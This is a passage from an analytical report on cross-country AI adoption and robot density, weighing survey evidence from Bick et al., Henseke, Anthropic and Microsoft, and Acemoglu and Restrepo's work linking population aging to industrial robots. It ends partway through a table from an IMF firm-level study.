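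Program rules sometimes create a better test. In 2024 Singapore gave citizens aged 40 and over a S$4,000 training credit, which they can spend on courses that include AI. Singaporeans aged 39 and 41 are alike in most other respects, so a jump in AI use at 40 would be good evidence that subsidized training raises adoption. A survey that recorded respondents' ages could detect such a jump, which Microsoft's national averages cannot show.

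## Firms, industries and management

Singapore can pay for its citizens' AI courses, but employers decide which AI tools most people may use at work and whether to redesign jobs to make use of them. Those decisions affect a country's output more than people's use of chatbots at home does.

### Personal use and use at work

A person can start using a free chatbot right away, but a company that wants AI to answer its customers must first settle who is liable for wrong answers, whether the provider may see confidential files, and how to connect the system to its records. Many people may therefore use AI in a country where few firms do. A firm can also use AI when most of its staff don't, as when a bank runs AI fraud checks that few employees see.

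*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers online in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. About 5,000 people in each country answered in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. On average, 51% used generative AI outside work and 34% used it for work. Americans were 11% to 41% more likely than workers in the European countries to use it outside work, and 18% to 68% more likely to use it for work.

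These results conflict with Microsoft's, because France was among the three countries in the survey with the lowest use at work, yet Microsoft put its AI User Share in early 2026 at 47.8%, compared with 31.3% for the United States. Private use cannot explain the conflict, since Americans in the survey also led the French in private use. People who join online survey panels probably use more AI than their neighbors, but that should be true in every country. The more likely cause is Microsoft's method, which has to infer most use on phones and Apple devices.

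An accountant who uses ChatGPT to finish a report an hour early adds to output only if the saved hour goes into other work that a customer will pay for. The employer can arrange that, for example by taking on more clients. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot at home may find it just as useful, but the plan adds almost nothing to GDP.

Bick and colleagues estimated the effect on output in two ways. First, they asked users how many more hours they would have needed without AI. If non-users are counted as saving nothing, AI saved 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and 1.4% in the European countries, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. Second, they compared industries and found that productivity had grown faster where more people or firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026), their summary of the study, applies this second result to the gap in AI use, which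 implies 3.2 points more productivity growth in the United States than in Europe since 2022.

The second figure is more than three times the first. Firms may gain in ways workers do not notice, such as through new products, but the industries that adopted AI fastest were probably also growing for other reasons. The researchers warn that the industry comparison does not establish causation.

### Which jobs take up AI

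In 2024, interviewers for the European Working Conditions Survey asked about 36,600 workers in 35 countries whether they used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", giving ChatGPT and similar tools as examples. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that 12% did, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. These figures are lower than those of Bick and colleagues partly because they are older, and partly because the interviewers visited a random sample, which includes people who would never join an online panel.

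Henseke used the answers to test whether people whose jobs AI could speed up are more likely to use it. The test relies on an index of exposure, which researchers built by having AI models rate how much a chatbot could speed up each task that people reported in an OECD skills survey. IT professionals are among the most exposed workers and refuse collectors are among the least. AI use rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

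Workers whose occupation was one standard deviation more exposed to AI were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use it. The gap fell to 4.9 points when Henseke compared people with similar education, computer use, employers and industries, so part of it comes from who holds the exposed jobs.

The link was much stronger in some countries than in others. Suppose that 30% of programmers and 2% of cleaners use AI in one country, and 9% and 1% in another. Each job is equally exposed to AI in both countries, but the gap in use between programmers and cleaners is 28 percentage points in the first and 8 in the second. Henseke calculated how steeply AI use rises with exposure in each of the 35 countries and looked for national traits that go with a steep rise.

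The strongest correlation, 0.88, was with the share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time. Henseke then checked whether other traits mattered among countries with similar computer use.

| National trait | Correlation with the slope, given computer use |
|---|---|
| Workers who had job training in the past year | 0.49 |
| Problem-solving and other abstract tasks in the average job | 0.41 |
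| Workers' say in decisions | 0.19 |
| GDP per worker | 0.04 |
| Workers with higher education | −0.13 |
| Self-employed workers | −0.18 |

Only the first two are statistically significant. Most of the training was not about AI, so Henseke suggests that any new tool is easier to take up in countries where people regularly learn new things at work.

The slope adds less information beyond a country's overall adoption rate than it seems to. If twice as many people in every occupation used AI, the slope would double too. Henseke argues that the close correlation between the two (0.89) is not automatic, because the slope would stay the same if use rose by the same number of points in every job. But use rarely grows that way, because hardly anyone in the least exposed jobs uses AI. So it is safer to treat computer use, training and abstract work as traits of countries with high adoption than as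 causes of a separate "conversion" of exposure into use.

Income may also matter despite the near-zero result for GDP per worker. Rich countries have more jobs done at a computer, so comparing countries with similar computer use removes one of the main ways income could raise AI use.

In exposed jobs, people with degrees, complex tasks or a say in their employer's decisions were more likely to use AI than others in the same occupation. Workplace size made no clear difference once Henseke accounted for these factors. Men used AI more than women (13.8% against 9.7%), and most of that gap was in the most exposed occupations.

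The same survey gives some evidence on why output might lag behind adoption. AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. But people whose jobs are already changing may be the first to try AI. Henseke used differences in exposure and national adoption to isolate the effect of AI, and found no clear one. In 2024, most users were probably fitting AI into the jobs they already had.

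### The gap between the United States and Europe

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. American workers spent 5.2% of all working hours using it, about twice the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times that in Germany, France and Italy. Prices can't explain these differences, since a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe.

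Surveys of firms agree less about the gap between the United States and the EU. In early 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services. Those figures leave out marketing, accounting and other office work, and five times as many EU firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. When the US Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, 17% of American firms reported using AI, compared with 20% in the EU. Bick and colleagues think the Census figure is too low, partly because Eurostat gives firms a list of specific technologies to choose from. They estimate a comparable American rate of 34% by extrapolating from the European data. A survey of senior executives put the American rate at 78%. Because the firm surveys differ so much, Bick and colleagues' conclusion that the United States leads rests mainly on surveys of workers.

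Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the study presented there, attributes most of the gap to management practices. The study's own results support a narrower claim about employers who encourage their staff to use AI.

Bick and colleagues first asked how much of the gap comes from each country's mix of workers and firms. They measured how AI use among Americans varies with age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size. From this they calculated what share of Americans would use AI if the United States had, say, Italy's mix. The drop from the actual American share to this hypothetical one is the part of the gap that the mix explains.

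| Part of the gap | Percentage points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation, industry and firm size | 4.1 | 37% |
| Age, education and sex | 2.0 | 18% |
| Unexplained | 4.8 | 45% |
| Average gap, both survey rounds | 10.9 | 100% |

Countries vary widely around the averages. The mix explains the whole gap for Sweden but none of it for the United Kingdom, which would use even less AI with the American mix.

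With employer encouragement of AI use added, the calculation explained almost the entire gap in every country except the United Kingdom, where it explained 67%. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap, leaving about a fifth for industry, firm size, education and everything else. This 80% overlaps with the earlier 55%, presumably because large firms and firms in computer-heavy industries are also the ones that encourage AI use. A slide in Sadun's *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the 80% as a share of what the mix leaves unexplained, but the study gives it as a share of the whole gap.

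Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those who were encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not. Among workers who had tools but no encouragement, 21% used AI. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

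The link between general management and AI use is indirect. Workers rated whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for it and deals with poor performers. Those who gave higher ratings used more AI, but only because their employers also encouraged it and provided tools. Among workers with the same encouragement, tools and training, the ratings no longer predicted AI use. Better-managed firms were also more likely to use AI in a 2023 British government survey, with 20% of the best-managed tenth using it, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth.

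Encouragement may partly be a result of adoption. Employers have more reason to promote AI where staff already find it useful, and people who use it are more likely to remember being told to. An employer who buys AI tools and urges everyone to use them has also more or less adopted AI already, so the encouragement doesn't explain much about why its staff use it. Adding encouragement raised the share of individual differences that the researchers could explain from under 20% to more than 40%. That jump is unusually large and might mean they were partly measuring the same thing twice. An experiment in which a company encouraged AI use in a random half of its offices in several countries would give much stronger evidence.

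The finding does shift the question from workers to managers. Sadun asks whether European employers encourage AI less because of their circumstances, such as strict labor laws and a shortage of skills, or because they don't know what AI can do and resist change. If circumstances are the reason, employers may be acting sensibly, and a campaign to promote AI would achieve little until those circumstances changed. If employers lack knowledge and resist change, Sadun suggests that governments could pay for AI licenses, test uses of AI in each industry and share the results, or help firms learn from each other.

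Research on computers provides some evidence for the second possibility. In 2012, Sadun, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen found that American-owned companies operating in Europe were better managed than other companies there and got more out of computers, although they worked under the same European laws.

Sadun also expects firms to change in jumps. Reorganizing a firm takes a lot of money and effort upfront, for experiments, retraining and arguments with experts whose skills lose value, so a manager may wait for years and then change everything at once. The smooth S-shaped diffusion curve would then be a poor guide to how fast firms adopt AI, and gaps between countries could widen before firms in the lagging countries reorganize.

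### What holds back European firms

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. Bick and colleagues note that the spread between countries about doubled over the same period. But the average share grew faster, by two and a half times, so relative differences between countries shrank slightly.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in the Productivity Institute working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, used Eurostat's survey to look for reasons for differences in AI adoption across 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. They looked at both firms that used any AI and "extensive" users, which had at least three kinds of AI technology.

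When Eurostat asked firms what keeps them from using AI, nearly a fifth named what Cette and colleagues call mismatch: a lack of expertise or suitable data, incompatible equipment, or no use for AI in the business. Nearly 10% had concerns about privacy, ethics or the law, and about 4% said AI cost too much. From 2021 to 2024, industries where more firms worried about cost or the law used AI less extensively. By 2025, only mismatch was still clearly related to lower use. Legal worries may fade as a technology becomes familiar, while firms discover how little usable data they have only when they try to use AI.

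Cost probably matters more than the 4% figure suggests, because firms that need to train staff or clean up their records may cite a lack of expertise or data instead of cost. Cette and colleagues also suspect that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers, in which case price could become a bigger obstacle later.

Industries that invested more in organizational capital, mostly managerial skills, before 2021 used more AI. An industry one standard deviation above average in this spending was about 0.18 standard deviations above average in extensive AI use over the whole period, and 0.47 in 2025 alone. ICT training and specialist staff had an effect about as large as the whole-period figure. These results support the link between management and AI using investment data and firms' answers instead of workers' opinions of their bosses. AI can't have caused the spending, which came before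 the AI boom, but well-run industries may differ from others in many ways that also affect AI use.

Average firm size made no difference to AI adoption when Cette and colleagues compared the same industry across countries. But in the survey by Bick and colleagues, 53% of Americans in workplaces with more than 250 people used AI, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. Large firms may use more AI mainly because they are common in industries that use a lot of it.

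The effect of public policy is harder to study because a national law applies to every industry at once. Cette and colleagues reasoned that strict rules on hiring and firing should matter most in industries with high staff turnover, such as hotels. If the rules slow AI adoption, the gap in AI use between these industries and low-turnover ones, such as chemicals, should depend on how strict a country's rules are. They found that stricter rules went with less extensive AI use in high-turnover industries, but had no clear relation to whether firms used any AI. One possible explanation is that a firm can try a chatbot without changing anyone's job but has to reorganize its staff to use AI widely.

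AI use was also lower where rules limited competition among suppliers of energy, transport and business services, and slightly higher where there was more support for research, though both results are weaker. The researchers found that digital-market regulation reduces AI use, but they consider this tentative because the rules varied little between countries. The results on job protection somewhat support the idea that European employers are responding to their circumstances.

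### American states

American states share most of their employment law, so job protection explains little of the difference in AI use between them. Anthropic found an income elasticity of about 1.8 across states, which implies that a state twice as rich as another would use Claude about 3.5 times as much. The same income gap between countries would make the richer one's use only 1.6 times as high.

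*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) finds that income accounts for less than half of the differences in use per person between states. In August 2025, use per person was 3.8 times the national average in the District of Columbia, 2.1 times in California, and at most 0.42 times in the lowest quarter of states. Commuters may exaggerate the District's lead, because the index divides use by the number of residents and many people who work there live in Maryland or Virginia.

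The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs is a better predictor. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that a 1% higher share goes with 0.36% more use. At that rate, doubling the share would raise use by only 28%, far too little to explain such large differences. Appel and colleagues may instead mean that one more percentage point of workers in these jobs adds 0.36 to a state's index.

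The pattern extends beyond programmers. States use Claude more when their jobs more closely match the tasks people bring to it, with more writers and designers and fewer truck drivers. This helps explain why use rises steeply with state income, because the richest states tend to specialize in office work that Claude is good at.

US states are also becoming more alike in their use of Claude. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.37 to 0.32 between August and November 2025. Appel and colleagues estimate that use per person could be equal across the country in two to five years, but they warn that, with only three months of data, they cannot rule out a much slower pace. The trend continued in an update from Anthropic (2026), with the ten highest-use states' share falling from 40% to 38%. The update found no such convergence between countries, as the top 20 countries' share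 of use per person rose from 45% to 48%.

### When automating a task pays

Wages differ far more between countries than between American states, and they affect whether a firm gains by replacing labor with AI. Economic models of automation use a simple condition. A firm saves money by automating a task if

W/A > price of the machine

Here W is the worker's hourly wage, the price is the machine's hourly cost, and A is the worker's output relative to the machine's. If a worker answers 10 customer emails an hour and an AI service answers 20, A is 0.5. The worker then needs two hours to match one hour of the service, which costs W/0.5, or twice the hourly wage.

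Suppose the service costs $12 an hour, including the time people spend checking its answers, and A is 0.5 everywhere. The table uses invented wages to show the saving from each hour of use.

| | High-wage country | Low-wage country | Very low-wage country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage (W) | $30 | $3 | $0.50 |
| Labor cost of the same output (W/A) | $60 | $6 | $1 |
| Saving when the service costs $12 | $48 | −$6 | −$11 |
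| Saving when the service costs $1.20 | $58.80 | $4.80 | −$0.20 |

At $12, the service saves firms money only where wages are above $6 an hour. If its price falls tenfold, that threshold drops to $0.60, so firms in the low-wage country gain by automating and those in the very low-wage country almost break even. In the high-wage country, the saving grows by less than a quarter. Cheaper AI should therefore change firms' decisions most in countries where wages are low.

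This fits the evidence that price matters little in rich countries. Few European firms name cost as an obstacle, and Appel, McCrory and colleagues found that businesses using Claude through its API are not very sensitive to price. About 77% of that use automates tasks, so the break-even condition is relevant to it. But their data cover only firms that already pay for Claude, not those that decided it was too expensive.

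The condition also leaves out the cost of getting started. Suppose a firm must spend $20,000 to connect the cheaper service to its records, and then uses it for 1,000 hours a year. The firm in the high-wage country would recover the money in about four months, and the one in the low-wage country in more than four years. Local programmers would charge less in the low-wage country, which would narrow the difference. Even a tenfold fall in model prices would not make it cheaper to clean up a firm's data.

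A also varies between countries. If workers in the low-wage country had worse equipment and answered only 5 emails an hour, A would be 0.25 and W/A would be $12, so the original service would just break even. A better model lowers A in every country and can make automation profitable even if the price stays the same. Wages change too, and a shortage of workers in an aging country can push them up.

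Many people use AI to help with their work rather than replace it, which makes the break-even point much lower. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, AI saved its users an average of 5.8% of their working time, or about ten hours a month for a full-time worker. At that rate, a $20 monthly subscription would pay for itself at any wage above $2 an hour, provided the employer put the saved time to use. Workers in poorer countries might save less, particularly if their jobs involve little writing or models handle their language badly.

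## Aging populations and industrial robots

Aging can raise factory workers' wages, which can make a machine worth buying even if it gets no cheaper or better. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) argues that this is a main reason why some countries use far more industrial robots than others. In 2014, the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea. Those three countries have aged much faster than the United States.

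### How aging could lead to more robots

The model divides the work in each industry into production tasks, such as welding and lifting, and support tasks, such as sales and accounting. In the model, people aged 21 to 55, labeled "middle-aged", do all the production tasks, and people aged 56 and over do all the support tasks.

Real workers do not divide so neatly, but the assumption has some basis. In American census data, the ratio of blue-collar workers to office and service workers drops sharply starting in workers' early to mid-fifties. Blue-collar workers may be retiring earlier rather than moving to office or service jobs, but factories lose them either way. In the parts of the United States most exposed to robots, jobs and wages fell between 1990 and 2007 mainly for people aged 35 to 54 and hardly at all for those over 65.

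As a population ages, factories compete for fewer middle-aged workers, so the wage for production work rises and the wage for support work falls. In industries where robots had been slightly too expensive, the higher production wage makes them worth buying, and firms adopt machines that were already on the market. Inventing robots that can take over more tasks also becomes more profitable, because firms will pay more for them.

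Lecture slides by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), also called *Demographics and Automation*, contain a simple version of the firm's decision. When a firm automates, its cost per unit of output changes by the factor

(R / W)^(α·θ)

Here W is the hourly wage for production work, and R is what a machine costs to do the same amount of work. α is the share of production tasks in the industry's work, and θ is the share of those tasks that existing machines can do. If, to use invented numbers, R is $25 and θ is 0.5, no firm automates at a wage of $24. If aging pushes the wage to $28, automation cuts costs by 3.3% in an industry where production tasks are 60% of the work, and by 1.1% where they are 20%. Aging should therefore add the most robots in industries that rely heavily on middle-aged workers and in industries where robots can do many of the tasks.

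New robots also take work from middle-aged people, which pushes their wage back down. In the model, aging still leaves that wage higher than before. But wages can fall in a country that imports robots without a shortage of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is why robots hurt American workers more than German ones. Because of these imports, a young country's adoption also depends partly on aging elsewhere. Factories around the world installed about 381,000 robots in 2017, and more than 80% of them came from Germany and Japan.

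### The test across 60 countries

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, estimates how many robots each country has by surveying the companies that supply them. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided its figures for 60 countries from 1993 to 2014 by the number of industrial workers (those in manufacturing, mining, construction and utilities). They used 1990 employment for every year, because otherwise a country that closed half its factories would seem to be automating.

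| | Robots per thousand workers, 1993 | Robots per thousand workers, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 faster-aging countries | 0.87 | 5.05 |
| 30 slower-aging countries | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| All 60 | 0.63 | 3.47 |

They measured aging as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. A rise from 40 older people per hundred younger adults to 50 is an increase of 10 percentage points. The 2025 values were United Nations forecasts, which they included because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one has to consider the workers it will be able to hire a decade later.

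The regression compares countries of similar income, population, schooling, initial age structure and world region:

yearly increase in robots per thousand workers = β × aging + controls + error

The simple estimate of β is 0.73, so a 10-point rise in the ratio is associated with 0.073 more robots per thousand workers each year, or 1.5 over the 21 years. The version that uses past birth rates gives 1.6, which Acemoglu and Restrepo quote. This is large compared with the average increase of about 3, though its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.6. Aging alone accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries.

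The ratio rises by 51 points in Germany and 28 in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that with German demographics the United States would have added about three more robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014, halving the difference between the two countries in robots added over that period. Germany was already ahead in 1993, so three robots are only about a third of the total gap in 2014. When they gave more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors, aging explained about 80% of the difference in robots added. MIT News's article about the research mentions only the 80% figure.

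Acemoglu and Restrepo excluded Japan from their sample, though it is the country people most often associate with both robots and aging, because its robot statistics included other machinery until 2000. They also excluded five oil-rich countries, partly because immigration shapes the age structure there, but kept Singapore, where immigration does the same.

### What past birth rates rule out

Robot adoption could cause populations to age, as well as result from aging. If robots take factory jobs, young people may emigrate to find work, leaving an older population behind. A simple comparison would then overstate the effect of aging on robot adoption. A factory boom that attracts young migrants would lead the comparison to understate it.

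To deal with both problems, Acemoglu and Restrepo used each country's average birth rates in seven five-year periods, from 1950–54 to 1980–84, as an instrument for aging. Robots spread mostly after 1990, so they cannot have affected those births. The estimate of β rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78, so migration seems to distort the simple comparison very little.

The seven birth rates predict aging less well among the 31 rich OECD countries, so the estimate for that group is less reliable. When the researchers replaced the seven rates with the percentage fall in the birth rate between 1960 and 1980, the prediction became much stronger and the estimated effect somewhat larger.

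Even with the instrument, a third factor could explain both early fertility decline and robot adoption. The regression controls for average schooling and income, but not for traits such as good technical schools or a government that favored manufacturing.

Comparing each country only with itself removes the effect of its permanent traits. To do this, the researchers split the years into 1993–2005 and 2005–2014 and tested whether each country added robots faster in the period when it was aging faster. The estimate was 0.9, close to the main result, but with a standard error of 0.5 it is barely distinguishable from zero. The published table also prints identical numbers for the ordinary and birth-rate versions of this test, presumably by mistake, so readers cannot compare the two. The evidence that aging matters within a country over time is much weaker than the evidence from differences between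 countries.

### Smaller estimates in an earlier draft

The estimated effect grew as the research went on. The first draft, *Demographics and Robots* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017), found that a 10-point rise in the ratio was associated with 0.9 more robots per thousand workers.

| Version | Extra robots per thousand workers for a 10-point rise | Share of the US–Germany gap that aging explains | Variation between countries that aging explains |
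|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | 0.9 | 25% | Nearly 40% |
| 2019 slides | 1.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 2021 article | 1.6 | 50% | 35% |

The definition of middle age also changed, from ages 26–55 in the draft to 21–55 in the article. This makes the comparison group about a sixth larger, so a 10-point rise in the newer ratio represents somewhat more aging. The new definition explains only a small part of the increase from 0.9 to 1.6, which must come mostly from other changes to the data and methods. It explains none of the doubling in the share of the gap, because rescaling the measure of aging would not change that share. A forecaster should treat 0.9 and 1.6 as two reasonable estimates, rather than treat the second as a correction of the first.

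The draft also cautioned that its estimates "do not necessarily correspond to causal effects", while the article argues that reverse causation and omitted factors do not drive the correlation. The checks the researchers added between the two versions make that claim more plausible, but they still had only 60 countries and no experiment.

### Checks on the explanation

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that aging from 1990 to 2015 and the aging forecast for 2015 to 2025 had effects of the same size on robot adoption, while aging from 1950 to 1990 had no predictive power. If a long-standing national trait explained why aging countries bought robots, the earlier aging should have predicted adoption equally well. The results fit the idea that firms respond to the workers they have and those they expect to have.

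Across 19 industries in 58 countries, aging countries installed more robots within the same industry, so the link between aging and robots isn't only due to countries like Germany making a lot of cars. The effect was larger in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers. In chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, a 10-point rise in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers went with 0.25 more robots per thousand workers each year, compared with 0.05 in textiles.

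This check uses figures for 58 countries that assume each country's industrial workers are spread evenly over the 19 industries. Only 24 countries had data on actual employment in all 19. In those countries, with birth rates as the instrument, the extra effect of aging in industries that rely on middle-aged workers was indistinguishable from zero once the researchers accounted for how many robots each industry already had. The extra effect in industries where robots can do more of the work held up in both samples. But anything that encourages automation would have its largest effect in those industries, so that finding is little evidence that a shortage of middle-aged workers is the reason.

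In trade data, countries that aged faster imported relatively more robots, automatic welding machines, looms and computer-controlled machine tools, but not relatively more computers, tractors or manual tools. This counts against the theory that older people save more and so make it cheaper for firms to invest, since cheap finance should raise purchases of every kind of machine. The finding on computers is also a reason not to assume that aging speeds up the adoption of AI software.

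The 2017 draft counted vending machines among the automation technologies that spread faster in aging countries. The article instead puts them in the comparison group, which aging should not affect, and finds no effect. The change makes sense because vending machines replace shop assistants, not factory workers, but it also makes the comparison group less convincing.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no consistent relationship between women's share of the workforce and robot adoption, which they called potentially puzzling. Women are less likely than men to do production work, so a rise in their share should make production workers scarcer and lead firms to install more robots. Rising education, which also draws people away from factory work, was associated with more robots in the OECD countries.

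The evidence within the United States uses the location of integrators, companies that install and program robots, because no official count of robots exists for local areas. Across 722 local labor markets, a 10-point rise in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers raised the chance of having an integrator by about 6.5 percentage points, from an average of 20%. This result appears only with the birth-rate instrument, and the simple comparison gives a rise of about 1.5 points. A large difference between the two estimates is not surprising, because Americans move between regions much more than people move between countries, and young workers go where the jobs are. The American evidence therefore depends entirely on the assumption that a region's birth rates in the 1950s and 1960s affect its factories today only through the age of its workers.

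Studies of sudden changes in the number of workers avoid these difficulties. When the United States ended a program for temporary Mexican farm workers in the 1960s, farms bought mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that machines could pick, according to work by Michael Clemens and colleagues that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite. Ethan Lewis found that metal plants in American cities that received fewer low-skilled immigrants in the 1980s adopted more automation. In Germany, where the government assigned some immigrants to particular regions, Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler found in *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation* (2024) that having more manual and unskilled workers led to fewer automation patents. All of these studies support the central step in the argument that aging leads to automation, which is that firms automate more when manual workers are hard to find, though none of them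 studies aging itself.

### Population growth or age structure?

In Ana Abeliansky and Klaus Prettner's model, robots are a kind of capital that can replace workers of any age. Where the population grows slowly, workers become scarce relative to capital, and robots become a better investment. Using data for 60 countries from 1993 to 2013, they found that a 1% increase in population growth went with a reduction of about 2% in the growth rate of robot density.

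Falling birth rates both slow population growth and age the workforce, so the two explanations for robot adoption are hard to tell apart. Their predictions differ for a country like Brazil, where the population is still growing but workers are getting older. Abeliansky and Prettner's model implies that population growth there should slow robot adoption, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's implies that aging should speed it up.

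When Acemoglu and Restrepo put aging and population growth into one regression, only aging still predicted robot adoption. They also separated the two age groups in their ratio and found that countries added more robots when they had fewer middle-aged people or more older people, with effects of about the same size. If workers of all ages were interchangeable, more older people should have meant fewer robots. These results favor age structure over population size, but Acemoglu and Restrepo proposed one of the two theories, so a test by a third party would be more convincing.

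### Robot density today

The regressions stop at 2014, but the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) has continued to publish robot density. It counts robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, so its figures are not comparable with those per thousand industrial workers. The 2025 figures below come from Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The 2024 figures come from the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* and Robotics 24/7's *IFR report*.

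| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 446 | 452 |
| Sweden | – | 392 |
| Denmark | – | 352 |
| United States | 307 | 323 |
| European Union | – | 240 |
| China | 166 | 193 |
| World | – | 152 |

South Korea's fall probably reflects a revision to the IFR's count of robots or workers, since Korean factories are unlikely to have scrapped an eighth of their robots in a year.

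In *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) ranked China third in the world for 2023, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees, just ahead of Germany and Japan. A year later China ranked 22nd, with 166, although it had more robots, because the IFR had switched to new employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. China has about 2 million robots, so a density of 166 implies about 120 million manufacturing workers, while the old figure implied roughly 40 million. The change also lowered the world average, which is why the IFR could report both 162 for 2023 and 152 for 2025 as records.

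Anyone who tested the theory in 2024 would have found that China, a middle-income country, had as many robots per worker as Germany. With the newer employment data, China has fewer than the United States.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea fits the theory best, with the fastest aging and the largest increase in robots of any country in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sample. Their main result held when they checked whether South Korea alone was producing it. But aging explains less than half of South Korea's robots. The ratio of older to middle-aged people there rises by somewhat more than Germany's 51 points. If it rises by 55, the estimate of 1.6 robots per 10 points implies about 9 more robots per thousand industrial workers than in a country that did not age. South Korea had 19.7 per thousand in 2014.

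Aging also cannot explain why South Korea now has more than twice Germany's robot density. A likelier reason is that electronics and cars, the two industries that use the most robots, make up a large part of Korean manufacturing.

Japan fits the theory less well. Its population is among the oldest in the world, but in 2014 it had fewer robots per industrial worker than Germany. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Race*, which used 2019 data, ranked Japan third in robot density and Germany fourth. Germany has since overtaken Japan, whose density rose by only 1% in 2025. One possible reason is that Japanese companies responded to the shortage of workers by building factories abroad, an option the model leaves out. Japan fits the part of the theory about invention better, since it has six of the world's major robot manufacturers, as many as Germany, while the United States has one.

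China's recent growth in robot density is the hardest to attribute to aging. According to Interempresas, its density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, or from about 78 to 193 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. That is a gain of 115, compared with about 62 in the European Union and 41 in North America. China is aging quickly because its birth rate nearly halved in the 1970s, so aging would predict an increase.

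The estimated effect of aging is too small to explain China's increase in robots. If China's ratio rises by as much as Germany's, the estimate implies that China would add about 0.4 more robots per thousand industrial workers each year than a country that is not aging, or 2 more over five years. China actually added 11.5 per thousand manufacturing workers. Counting construction and other industrial workers might cut that to about 6, which is still three times as many. The estimate comes from years when robots were more expensive and less capable, so aging may have a larger effect now, but the effect would have to be much larger to explain the increase.

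Government policy could also explain why some countries install more robots. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, and the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Aging and policy overlap as explanations if the government adopted the strategy partly because it expected a shortage of workers. The mix of industries doesn't help separate them. Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery bought the most robots in China, but these industries lead in most countries because robots suit their work.

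Comparing Chinese provinces would be more informative. They share a national strategy, but their birth rates fell at different times. If aging speeds up robot adoption, provinces where births fell earlier should have added robots faster. Researchers would have to account for the hundreds of millions of workers who have moved between provinces, and for provincial robot subsidies.

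## Aging populations and AI software

Aging could push a country's AI use up or down. If it makes workers scarce, firms pay more for them, so software that does part of their work saves more money. But older people take up new software more slowly than younger people, so a country with more of them may have fewer users.

The finding that aging countries install more robots supports the first prediction only if AI replaces the workers who are becoming scarce. Robots do the work of middle-aged factory workers. Generative AI mostly writes, summarizes and codes, and many people keep office jobs into their sixties. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, aging makes office work cheaper, which reduces the incentive to automate it, and in their data aging countries did not import relatively more computers. Japan is short of nurses, drivers and builders, but it has more applicants than openings for clerical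 jobs.

### A test on firms in 144 countries

Nguyen (2026) tested the link on individual firms in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. The sample has 89,380 firms in 144 countries, surveyed between 2022 and 2025 in the World Bank Enterprise Surveys, which cover private companies with at least five employees.

The surveys ask firms whether they have introduced a new or improved process and, if so, to describe it. Nguyen had Claude sort the 14,001 descriptions into three groups: explicit AI, such as machine learning or a chatbot; automation or robots with no mention of AI; and everything else. The 1,656 firms in the first two groups, 1.9% of the sample, count as adopters. Only 221 of them mentioned AI. The other 87% had installed ordinary automation, such as a production line that replaced manual work, so the main result provides little evidence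 about AI software.

The measure of aging is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 15 to 64. It ranges from under 3 in the youngest African countries to over 38 in Germany and Japan. The regression compares firms of similar size and sector in countries with similar income and internet use, and adjusts for world region and survey year. Firms were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI software if their country's ratio was 10 points higher, a difference equal to about a third of the average adoption rate.

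| Firms and measure | Share that adopted | Change for a 10-point higher ratio | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or automation, all firms | 1.9% | +0.6 points | Yes |
| Manufacturing | 2.9% | +1.2 | Yes |
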